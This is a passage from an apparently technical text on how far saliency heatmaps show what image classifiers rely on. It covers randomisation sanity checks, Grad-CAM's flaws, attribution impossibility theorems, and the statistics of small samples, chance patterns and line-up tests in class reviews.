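Even the successful groups took a lot of human work. Automatic clustering, the last computational step of the method, almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender plotted the maps as points on a plane, with similar maps close together, and outlined the groups by hand. Two common ways of making these plots, t-SNE and UMAP, sometimes gave different impressions, and UMAP tended to break the largest group into several pieces that looked like separate strategies. The choice of layer mattered most. For one version of the squares, a middle layer separated the groups better than the second-to-last layer, while the more complex pictures usually needed one of the last layers. The look of the heatmaps was a poor guide to the quality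 of the groups, which were sometimes useless when the maps looked good and excellent when they looked poor.

The researchers found the right settings by trial and error, and they could tell which settings worked because they knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would have found the same groups.

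## The case that heatmaps do not show what a classifier relies on

Average maps, part tables and clusters are all built from individual heatmaps, so they can't correct a heatmap that marks the wrong place. Sceptics think this invalidates most class reviews. If a method marks a region that the classifier didn't use in one picture, it will probably do the same in others. A reviewer who finds the same bright region in a hundred maps may therefore have learned about the method or the pictures rather than the classifier.

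### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it keeps

The argument depends on the difference between random and systematic error. The value of a heatmap at one position is the sum of three parts:

$$H_i = T_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the value that a faithful heatmap of picture $i$ would have there. The systematic error $b$ is the same in every picture, while the random error $\varepsilon_i$ varies between pictures and averages zero. Averaging $n$ maps leaves $b$ unchanged but shrinks the random error to about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is its typical size in a single map.

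Suppose a classifier ignores the lower-left corner, so $T_i$ is 0 there for every picture, and the random error is typically 0.5. The table compares a method that has no systematic error with one that adds 0.2 to the corner every time:

| Number of maps | Average without systematic error | Average with systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.5 |
| 25 | 0 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 ± 0.05 | 0.2 ± 0.05 |
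| 2,500 | 0 ± 0.01 | 0.2 ± 0.01 |

A single map is too noisy to support any conclusion about the corner. With 2,500 maps, a reviewer using the biased method would be almost certain that the classifier relies on the corner, and would be wrong. Similarly, if scales read two kilos too high, averaging a month of daily readings gives a precise weight that is still two kilos too high.

Subtracting the average map of other classes removes a systematic error that is the same for every class, such as a line caused by padding, but not one that depends on what is in the picture. If a method only traces outlines, its maps will show horse shapes for horses and ship shapes for ships. Subtracting the average ship map from the horse maps would leave a horse shape, which a reviewer could easily take for the evidence the classifier uses.

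### Heatmaps of networks with random weights

Some methods do seem to trace outlines. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this with two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and made a new heatmap of the same picture after each step. The largest network, Inception v3, took 17 steps, after which nothing it had learned was left. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network on the result, so it could only memorise. It reached more than 95% accuracy on its training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

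If a heatmap depends on what the network has learned, both changes should alter it a great deal. These are the results for random weights:

| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how the score responds to each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the channels of a late layer | Map changes |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | Hardly any change |
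| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM | Hardly any change |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Does the same with gradients collected on the way from a blank picture to the real one | Looks similar, but the signs change |

Guided Backprop's maps changed visibly when the labels were randomly shuffled, but they still covered most of a handwritten digit and would have looked plausible to someone who didn't know about the shuffling. In Integrated Gradients' maps, a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized.

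Part of the reason is that a picture multiplied by random numbers is still recognisable, especially if it has a black background, because zero times anything is zero. The same concern applies to the basic version of LRP, which gives the same map as gradient × input in networks that use ReLUs and have no constant terms. Convolution adds to the effect. In an even patch of sky, neighbouring filter positions respond in the same way, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. At an outline the responses differ, so the outline shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

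Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a classifier. The two looked strikingly similar. Someone who expects a network to recognise birds by their shape will probably accept an outlined bird as confirmation, and a hundred as strong confirmation, even though an edge detector would have produced the outlines too.

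### Objections to the randomisation tests

The tests have prompted serious criticism, some of it from people who helped invent LRP. One objection concerns the signs of the values in a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients maps hardly changed if they ignored the signs, but if they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Whether the method fails therefore depends on how one displays the map, and it does fail for a reviewer who looks at absolute values, as many do.

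In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the pictures used in the earlier tests. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and a random network may well respond to the digit too. The two maps then look alike even if the method works. To tell a working method from a failing one, they put two small photographs in one picture, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. In their examples, Guided Backprop, which had failed the earlier tests, marked only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one, so its maps could depend on what a network had learned.

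The examples don't justify using Guided Backprop on ordinary photographs, where a single object usually fills the middle and a reviewer still can't tell a trained network's maps from a random one's. Yona and Greenfeld also agree that nobody should use a heatmap method that doesn't depend on the model. Their more serious objection is that the tests may be too easy. If both the plain gradient and Guided Backprop pass on suitable pictures, passing gives no reason to prefer either.

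Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make the most detailed criticism, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared the tests with a form of occlusion on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each heatmap method, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, although the gradient does better in the randomisation tests. They give two reasons for the mismatch:

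- Noise gets a good score. Two maps made of random dots never resemble each other, so a useless method that draws random dots would pass with distinction. Plain gradients are noisy, and this helps them.

- A network with random upper layers isn't a completely different network. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever happens above them. In a ResNet, some connections carry values past a layer unchanged, and randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful heatmap ought to stay similar in that case.

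Binder and colleagues also calculated how likely strong signals are to stay important under random weights. By their formula, if one of two equally large groups of neurons is ten times as active as the other, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to the next neuron is at most about 3%. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers therefore tend to stay bright in the heatmap.

The occlusion results and the randomisation results may both be right. A trained network often uses an object's outline, so a method that traces outlines can mark the right pixels without depending much on the network. It would then do well on most images but fail on those where the network uses something unexpected, which are the ones a search for shortcuts is meant to find.

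Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not to rank methods. They don't dispute that a change in the model's behaviour should change the heatmap. Researchers still use the test, and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a more interpretable transformer, reports low similarity between heatmaps from before and after randomisation. It takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees, although maps of random dots would also have low similarity.

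### Heat where the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the 2018 tests, but it can still mark parts of a picture that have no influence on the output. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* traces this to the step in which Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel. Take a channel with only two cells, both with the value 2. The layers above use the upper cell, where the gradient is 1, and ignore the lower cell, where it is 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies both cells by that, so each gets a heat of 1. HiResCAM leaves out the averaging and multiplies cell by cell:

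$$L^c_{r,s} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{r,s}}\, A^k_{r,s}$$

The upper cell now gets 2 and the lower cell 0, which is correct.

To measure the size of the problem, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of the network VGG16 on ImageNet with some of its connections removed. Its last convolutional layer has 14 rows of cells, and they permanently set to zero all weights leading from the bottom nine rows to the rest of the network. The top five rows still draw on a fairly large part of the picture, but the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, can't influence the output. The network still worked well, with an accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network with those connections intact.

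They then made two sets of 100 pictures, one by joining photographs and the other with an image generator. Each picture shows two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the invisible strip. For each map of the predicted class, they divided the strength of the heat in the strip by its strength in the whole map, measuring strength as the square root of the summed squares. A faithful map would score 0%, and a completely even map would score about 49%, given the strip's area.

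| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM puts less heat in the strip than an even map would, so its heatmaps do depend on the network. But it should put none there, and the error doesn't average out. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that for a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected heat in the invisible part is above zero wherever the picture isn't black, and that its guaranteed minimum rises with the brightness of the spot. The error is therefore systematic and depends on the picture's content. If a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in the invisible strip, Grad-CAM could mark the tag in every one of them, and a class review would report a shortcut that the network couldn't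 use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau point out in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, the IJCAI 2025 version of their paper, that Grad-CAM passes the randomisation tests, so passing them isn't enough to show that a method marks only what the network uses.

The error can also hide a shortcut from a reviewer who sees only the Grad-CAM map. In one example from the HiResCAM paper, Grad-CAM marks only a potted plant, while HiResCAM shows that the network also used other parts of the scene.

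The flaw doesn't affect every network. Many networks, including the ResNets, average each channel of the last layer over the whole picture and then apply a single layer of weights. In such a network the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging it changes nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps. A reviewer can check this quickly by looking at how the network ends. HiResCAM can also leave blank parts of the picture that the network sees. In the cut network it left 61% of the picture blank, although only 24% was invisible. Its guarantee covers the cells of the last layer, and each cell also draws on pixels beyond the block it stands for.

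### What the impossibility theorems cover

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods with two popular properties, completeness and linearity, can't avoid all these errors. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this picture and its output for a baseline, such as a black picture. It is linear if, in a model that only adds up separate contributions, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

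A one-pixel example shows why these properties don't help. The baseline is black (0), and the pixel's brightness in the picture is 0.8. Model A's output rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.4, then stays at 1. Model B's output also rises to 1 at 0.4, but then falls and passes through 0 at 0.8. Completeness requires the pixel's score to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. The score is therefore 1 for model A, even though making the pixel slightly brighter or darker wouldn't change the output, and 0 for model B, even though it would.

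The theorem generalises this. Choose any two ways in which a model might respond to changes in a feature near its present value. There are always models of both kinds that receive the same score for that feature. No rule for interpreting the score can therefore guarantee a better result than tossing a coin. Two conditions must hold:

- The baseline must lie outside the range of changes one is asking about.

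- The family of possible models must be flexible enough to bend in the required places, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, and for very small changes the plain gradient gives the right answer. The first condition matters more for class reviews. Model A's output does change if the pixel turns black, and the score of 1 describes that change correctly. The theorem doesn't cover the question of what would happen if a feature took its baseline value.

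A worst-case theorem would also matter little if the bad cases were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues looked at averages. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction the output is moving for 25% to 50% of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of three standard sets of small pictures and tried to tell from the scores which pixels the output was sensitive to. All the methods they tried on pictures, including the plain gradient and LIME, performed close to guessing. The results were similar whether they changed a pixel by up to 1% or up to 50% of its range. But they treated each pixel as a feature and changed only one at a time. A class review looks at larger regions, such as corners, tags and faces, and a method that is useless for single pixels may still be useful for a whole tag. The experiments didn't include Grad-CAM or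 LRP.

The remedy proposed with the theorem is to run the model many times on changed inputs. For ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would be enough to find more than 90% of the cases where the output is sensitive, without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. Occlusion is a much cruder version of the same idea, so the theorem is not an argument against heatmaps made by changing the picture.

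*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and the proof was checked in Lean. When features go together in the data, as horses and riders do, equally good models can differ in which feature matters more. No ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete. This doesn't prevent anyone from reviewing one particular network, but it is a reason not to conclude from that network's heatmaps that any classifier trained on the same pictures would work the same way.

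### Agreement with radiologists

Many researchers check heatmaps against experts' judgments. The CheXlocalize comparison did this on a large scale. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 chest X-rays, and three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. Of seven heatmap methods and three network designs, Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally came closest to the experts. The table compares this combination with the three radiologists. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and a hit means the brightest point lies inside the expert's outline.

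| | Overlap | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten findings | 24% worse | 29% worse |
| Lung lesions | 76% worse | 66% worse |
| Findings where the heatmaps were significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where they were significantly better | 2 | 0 |

The heatmaps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid. They did better when the network was more confident.

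These numbers measure plausibility. The radiologists outlined where the disease is without knowing what the network had used. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube, a faithful heatmap highlights the tube and gets a poor score, while a heatmap that wrongly highlights the lung gets a good one. A poor score can therefore come from a bad heatmap, a network that uses a shortcut, or both, and a good score doesn't rule out either problem.

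The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, but the brightest point of the heatmap lay on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM may be too coarse for a thin tube, or the network may recognise very ill patients, who tend to have tubes, by other signs. The second explanation would matter to a hospital, but more expert outlines could not distinguish it from the first. One would have to remove the devices from the X-rays and see whether the prediction changes.

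### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap shows only which region a classifier relies on, not which property of that region. The diagnosis of an enlarged heart depends on the heart's size, so a heatmap that covers the heart looks right. But it would look the same whether the network measured the heart's width or reacted to its brightness, which can depend on a hospital's equipment.

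More heatmaps don't help identify which property a classifier relies on, because the properties of an object usually occur together throughout its class. If the heat lies on the flanks of a hundred zebras, the network may be using the stripes, the lack of colour, the horse-like outline or the size of the animal in the frame, since all hundred zebras have all four. Only unusual pictures, such as one of a horse under a striped blanket, show some of these properties without the others, and a review of typical zebras won't include any.

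It is even harder for a heatmap to show that a classifier relies on something being absent, as with the cats that were classified as dogs because they had no watermark. Grad-CAM and LRP both multiply by the activity of neurons. A neuron that detects watermarks is inactive when there is none, so it contributes nothing to the map, and the empty corner stays dark even though a watermark there would have changed the prediction. Occlusion also fails, because covering an empty corner with grey doesn't put a watermark in it. A network can learn to respond actively to a plain corner, and then the corner may light up, but it doesn't have to learn this. This is a serious gap in medicine, where doctors often diagnose from what is missing. In a collapsed lung, for instance, the normal pattern of lung tissue no longer reaches the edge of the chest.

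### Shortcuts that heatmaps did find

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from the source tag on the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps of the same photograph highlighted the tag for the classifier that relied on it and the horse for the one that didn't. An edge detector couldn't have done this, because it would have produced the same output for both classifiers. The comparison resembles a randomisation test but avoids the main weakness that Binder and colleagues criticise, since both classifiers were fully trained and worked. Heatmaps also pointed to a shortcut in the blue borders of the aeroplane pictures, and changes to the pictures then confirmed it.

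A sceptic can answer that the confirmation came from cutting and pasting parts of images, not from the heatmaps, and that researchers rarely publish the suspicious regions that turned out to mean nothing. Without a count of those, nobody can say how often a lead from a heatmap is right. Some leads are wrong, since a 2022 study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found heatmaps that pointed to shortcuts the model didn't use. But a sceptic who answers this way concedes that heatmaps can be worth following up, which would be impossible if they had nothing to do with the classifier.

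So the case against heatmaps in general fails. Some methods clearly respond to what a network has learned, the flaw in Grad-CAM depends on how the network is built, and the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues cover neither Grad-CAM nor the effect of setting a feature to its baseline value. The sceptics are right, though, that agreement among many heatmaps can't show that the method behind them is faithful, and that a bright region alone doesn't show that the classifier relies on it.

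This weakens reassuring reviews more than alarming ones. Heat on a copyright tag is surprising, and a reviewer can remove the tag and check whether the prediction changes. When the heat falls on the lesion, as everyone hoped, reviewers tend to stop there, although a method that traces outlines or a Grad-CAM map that spreads too far could have produced the same picture.

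## How many heatmaps are enough, and when a repeated region is chance

Even if every heatmap is faithful, a reviewer who looks at a few dozen sees only a sample of a class that may hold thousands of images. The sample can miss a real pattern or show one that the class as a whole doesn't have. Both risks are larger than most people expect, and simple probability is enough to calculate them.

### How often a few maps miss a shortcut

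Suppose a shortcut shows up in a share $p$ of a class's heatmaps, and a reviewer draws $n$ of them at random. Each map lacks the shortcut with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, the chance that all of them lack it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n$$

If the source tag lights up in a fifth of the horse maps, five random maps will miss it with a probability of $0.8^5 = 0.33$, so one reviewer in three would see no sign of it. To be 95% certain of seeing at least one such map, a reviewer needs $(1-p)^n \le 0.05$, which means

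$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is 13.4, so 14 maps. The numbers grow quickly for rarer shortcuts:

| Share of maps with the shortcut | Missed by 5 maps | Missed by 30 maps | Maps needed to see one | Maps needed to see three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 0.1% | 14 | 30 |
| 5% | 77% | 21% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 95% | 74% | 299 | 628 |

The last two columns show how many maps are needed for 95% certainty. The final column is probably more realistic, because people rarely see a pattern in a single bright corner. A viewer who becomes suspicious only at the third bright corner needs about twice as many maps as one who becomes suspicious at the first. For rare shortcuts, dividing 3 by the shortcut's share gives approximately the number of maps needed to see it once. For a share of 0.01, this gives 300, which is almost exactly right.

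The same formula shows that a clean review does little to rule out a shortcut. If none of 30 maps has a bright corner, the true share could still be about 10%, because a share of 9.5% would give that result 5% of the time ($0.905^{30} \approx 0.05$). In a class of 1,000 pictures, almost a hundred could still have the shortcut.

When the pattern does turn up, the count is less exact than it looks. Say 12 of 30 maps have a bright corner, or 40%. A true share $p$ is compatible with this if the observed 40% lies within about two standard errors of it:

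$$|0.4 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{30}}$$

Every share from 25% to 58% satisfies this condition, so the corner might matter in a quarter of the class or in more than half. If 120 of 300 maps highlight the corner, the range narrows to 35–46%.

All these figures assume independent draws, and medical images often violate this assumption. Suppose 30 scans come from six patients, five from each, and a mark appears on either all of a patient's scans or none. If 20% of patients have the mark, the chance of missing it is $0.8^6 \approx 26\%$, not the 0.1% in the table, because the 30 maps give only six independent chances to see it. Video frames and series of photographs from one photographer cause the same problem.

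### How often chance produces a pattern

Now suppose there is nothing to find. Divide each heatmap into a grid of 3 by 3 cells, and let the brightest cell be completely random, so that each cell has a chance of 1/9. A reviewer looks at five maps and notices when the same cell leads in at least three of them. For one particular cell, the probability is

$$10\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^2 + 5\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^4\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^5 = 0.0115$$

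The three terms cover the cases where a cell leads in exactly three, four or five of the five maps. Two cells can't both lead in at least three of the five, so we can add the probabilities for the nine cells, which gives 0.104. About one class in ten will therefore show a "pattern" by chance alone.

Ten per cent may seem tolerable, but reviewers seldom stop at one class. Over 20 classes, again assuming independence, the chance of at least one such pattern is

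$$1 - (1 - 0.104)^{20} = 0.89$$

On average there will be two. Someone who looks at five maps for each of 20 classes and reports the most striking result will almost certainly find something to report.

Real heatmaps aren't uniformly random, which makes misleading repeats more likely. The centre tends to be bright in every class. If it is the brightest region in 40% of the maps of every class, the chance that it is brightest in at least three of five is 32%, so about six classes in 20 will seem to have a special preference for the centre. Those maps really are bright at the centre, but they don't show that the six classes differ from the other 14.

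Larger samples help a great deal. These are the chances that the centre leads in at least 60% of a class's maps when its true share is 40%:

| Centre leads in at least | Chance |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 maps | 32% |
| 12 of 20 maps | 6% |
| 30 of 50 maps | 0.3% |

The 20 classes in the calculation share a network, so their patterns aren't fully independent. For example, a bright strip caused by padding may appear in most classes, and finding it in ten of them is then closer to one observation than to ten.

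Viewers also don't decide beforehand to look only for single cells. If they see heat spread along the top or left, they will report "the top edge" or "the left side". Suppose a viewer would accept any row or column that contains the brightest cell in at least four of five maps. With random maps, some row meets this standard 14% of the time, and so does some column. The chance of finding at least one such row or column is 25%. Accepting corners, diagonals and "anywhere but the middle" would raise it further, and a viewer who accepts enough kinds of pattern will find one in most sets of five.

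Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, treat this as a general problem of exploring data by eye. They note that the statistician John Tukey, who championed such exploration, called it "destructively foolish" to treat its findings as confirmed. A reviewer who names the pattern only after looking at the heatmaps has in effect run many tests and reported only the successful one.

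### Selection makes both errors worse

The formulas also assume that the maps are a random sample. In practice, people often choose them, and each way of choosing distorts the result differently.

Showing only correct predictions can hide shortcuts that cause errors. Suppose that out of every 100 pictures classified as horses, 80 are horses and 20 are mistakes. The heatmaps mark a source tag in 8 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, or 20% overall. If ten maps are chosen at random from all the pictures classified as horses, there is an 11% chance that none of them marks the tag. That chance rises to 35% if the ten come only from correct predictions, because only a tenth of those maps mark the tag. It is close to zero if they come only from mistakes.

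Showing only the most confident images can lead a reviewer to overestimate or underestimate how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. If the tag adds to the horse score, tagged pictures gather at the top of the list, and a reviewer may conclude that the whole class depends on the tag. But a shortcut that changes the decision only in doubtful cases may not appear in the top images.

Choosing the most attractive maps for a figure is the strongest form of selection. Suppose a medical classifier's heat falls on the lesion in only 5% of its maps. Four maps picked at random would all show heat on the lesion about once in 160,000 attempts. But someone who makes 100 maps and picks the best four can fill the figure with such maps 74% of the time. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers want examples that readers can understand, and a map with heat scattered over the picture makes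 a poor illustration.

### Four leaves and eight retinal scans

Two papers from 2026 with the same first author treat a handful of examples differently. Sherifi, Rustemi and colleagues (2026), in *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C*, trained a small network to recognise plant diseases in photographs of leaves. It sorts the leaves into 38 classes with 99.53% accuracy. They show Grad-CAM maps for four correctly classified leaves. In all four, the heat lies on the diseased spots and not on the background, and they describe this as "confirming" that the classifier bases its decisions on relevant features.

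Four leaves are too few to confirm this. They represent at most four of the 38 classes, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose them. Even if they were a random sample, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, which would produce that result about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). A shortcut that appears in a fifth of the maps would be absent from four random ones 41% of the time. The researchers also report failures, including maps of misclassified leaves where the heat was often spread over the whole leaf, but they base their claim about the classifier's decisions on the four successes.

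The validation set had 17,572 images, and the network took about a second to classify each one on an old laptop graphics card, so making a few hundred more maps should have taken minutes.

Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026), in *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, trained a similar network on cross-sectional scans of the retina. The four classes are healthy retinas and three conditions: CNV, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina; DME, in which fluid collects in the centre of the retina; and drusen, which are small deposits. They made Grad-CAM maps for four correct and four wrong predictions, taken from the first ten batches of test images. They then noticed that the test files were sorted by class, so all eight examples came from the CNV folder, which alone held 3,746 scans.

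They disclose this plainly, limit their statements to CNV, and list the restricted sample among the study's limitations, which is good practice. The accident is easy to repeat. File order often follows class, hospital, date or patient, so the first files in a folder are often not a random sample, even though choosing them feels arbitrary.

The network predicted CNV for four of the eight mapped images, DME for three, drusen for one and healthy retina for none. Its main weakness was its drusen predictions, of which 285 out of 1,137 were wrong, but only one map is available for investigating why.

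The maps for wrong predictions appeared less concentrated than those for correct ones. Eight maps could be enough to support this comparison. If a rater who didn't know which predictions were correct had ranked the four maps for correct predictions as more concentrated than the other four, that ranking would have had only a 1 in 70 probability by chance. But the researchers point out that nobody measured concentration. The correct predictions also had probabilities between 0.89 and 0.96, while three of the four wrong ones were below 0.75, so the difference might reflect confidence rather than correctness.

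The scans may not be independent either. The paper lists 109,309 images from 2,442 patients, about 45 per patient, and the images were split into training and test sets without grouping them by patient.

### Why small samples feel convincing

Trained researchers make such mistakes too. In *Belief in the law of small numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) asked people at meetings of mathematical and other psychologists to suppose that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a just-significant result, and to estimate the chance that ten further subjects would give a significant result on their own. The median answer was 0.85. A reasonable estimate is about 0.48, and only 9 of 84 respondents answered between 0.40 and 0.60.

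They think this happens because people expect even a small sample to resemble the population it comes from. In their example, which is similar to reading a few heatmaps, a psychologist wants to know which of two toys infants prefer, and four of the first five infants choose the same one. Many psychologists would then feel some confidence that infants prefer that toy. But if the infants had no preference, a result at least this lopsided would still occur with probability 3/8, because 12 of the 32 equally likely sequences have at least four choices of the same toy.

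Tversky and Kahneman also explain why experience doesn't correct the habit of trusting small samples. When a new result differs from the old one, people with this habit look for a cause and usually find one, so they never recognize chance variation. A heatmap reviewer can easily do the same. If four maps have a bright corner and the fifth doesn't, the reviewer may attribute the difference to the odd angle of the fifth horse and go on believing that the classifier relies on the corner. Tversky and Kahneman recommend calculation because intuition is unreliable here.

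Paying people for good judgments doesn't seem to remove the bias. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) offered incentives in two coin-flip experiments, and participants still exaggerated how likely short sequences were to be balanced and trusted large samples too little. Someone with both biases would draw too strong a conclusion from five heatmaps and would also underestimate the evidence from five hundred.

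Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* that the problem extends to looking at charts, where viewers can mistake patterns in noise for real insights. How often this happens probably varies. *Odds and insights*, a later study, argues that it depends on what viewers stand to gain or lose and on how the charts show uncertainty. A standard heatmap doesn't show uncertainty, so it doesn't help viewers tell real patterns from noise.

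### Picking the real class out of a line-up

If people tend to see patterns in noise, we can test whether they can tell real data from noise. In *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a test modelled on the police line-up, in which a witness picks the suspect from among innocent people. The viewer sees one plot of the real data among 19 plots of data from which a computer has removed the pattern, for example by shuffling. If the viewer picks the real plot as the most different, the result has a p-value of 1/20, because the viewer would pick a real plot with nothing special about it one time in 20 by chance.

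This solves the problem of patterns named after looking. The viewer doesn't have to say in advance what to look for, since any feature that catches the eye can catch it in the 19 decoys too. The same procedure could work for a class review:

1. Draw 16 images at random from those classified as "horse" and arrange their heatmaps in one panel, without the photographs.

2. Shuffle the class labels of all the heatmaps and fill 19 further panels with 16 maps each from the shuffled "horse" class.

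3. Put the real panel in a random position, using the same colours and scale for all 20.

4. Ask someone who has never seen the real panel to choose the one that differs most from the rest, and then to explain the choice.

The third step matters because, as *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) points out, giving the real data their own colour builds the difference into the plot and leaves nothing to test. The fourth step excludes the original reviewer. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) makes this a condition of the test, and Buja and colleagues allow analysts to test themselves only once, because afterwards they will recognise the real plot.

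Shuffling also accounts for the bright centre. The decoys contain maps from every class, so they have bright centres too, and the real panel stands out only if the horse maps differ from those of other classes. A correct choice doesn't reveal a shortcut, because horses have similar outlines and the viewer may have recognised the shape. The explanation in the fourth step is useful here because "the lower-left corner" calls for a very different follow-up from "they all look like animals".

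An example in the paper by Buja and colleagues shows why the decoys are necessary. A program searched measurements of 3,571 genes in 72 leukaemia patients for the view of the data that best separated the types of leukaemia, and it found one that separated them clearly. But when the researchers shuffled the diagnoses and ran the search again, most of the shuffled plots showed separate groups too. With so many genes and so few patients, the program could nearly always find some separation. The real plot still had the clearest separation, so there was a real difference between the types, but the presence of separate groups was not evidence of it. Programs that sort heatmaps into clusters may likewise find separate groups when there is no real difference.

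The published method closest to a heatmap line-up uses geographical maps. In *Map Line-ups*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2014) hid a map of cancer deaths in Texas among five maps with no spatial pattern. Readers who find the real map have some evidence that deaths cluster in space, though a random guess would be right one time in six.

Several viewers can strengthen the evidence. If three people look at a line-up of 20 panels and two pick the real one, the probability of at least two correct guesses is

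$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.007$$

This is too optimistic, because all three saw the same panels. If the real panel looks odd by chance, it will look odd to everyone, and their agreement adds little evidence. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) therefore adjusts the calculation for the dependence between the panels in a line-up.

*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) reports that results depend on the viewers' eyesight and the design of the plots, and that it can be hard to create decoys that match the real data in everything except the pattern of interest. A viewer's failure to pick out the real panel is also weak evidence that there is no pattern. If the tag appears in a fifth of the maps, a panel of 16 contains about three bright corners, which a viewer could easily overlook.

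Buja and colleagues also suggest a training exercise named after the Rorschach inkblot test. The viewer examines a series of plots, most or all made from shuffled data, and reports every pattern they find. The share of shuffled plots in which they report a pattern is their false alarm rate. Doing this exercise with shuffled heatmaps for an hour would probably make most reviewers more careful.

### The dead salmon and the choice of an alternative

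In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some spots in its brain appeared to respond because the analysis tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests. Reviewing 20 classes with five heatmaps each has the same problem, since with that many classes, the same region can recur in one class's heatmaps by chance.

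*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining AI systems has a similar problem, and that correcting for the number of tests solves only the easy part of it. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with explicit alternatives, such as a network with random weights, a partly trained network or shuffled labels. One chooses a number $T$ that measures the finding, calculates it for the real case and for $B$ versions of the alternative, and counts how often the alternative does at least as well:

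$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{alternative}} \ge T_{\text{real}}\}}{B + 1}$$

For a class review, $T$ could be the number of maps whose brightest cell is the lower-left one. Suppose 12 of the 30 horse maps meet this condition. A program shuffles the class labels 100 times, and in two of the shuffles the "horse" class reaches 12 or more. The p-value is then 3/101, or about 0.03. This test works like the line-up, but with a program in place of the viewer. It can use many more decoys, but someone has to define $T$ first, so it can't detect an unexpected pattern that $T$ doesn't measure.

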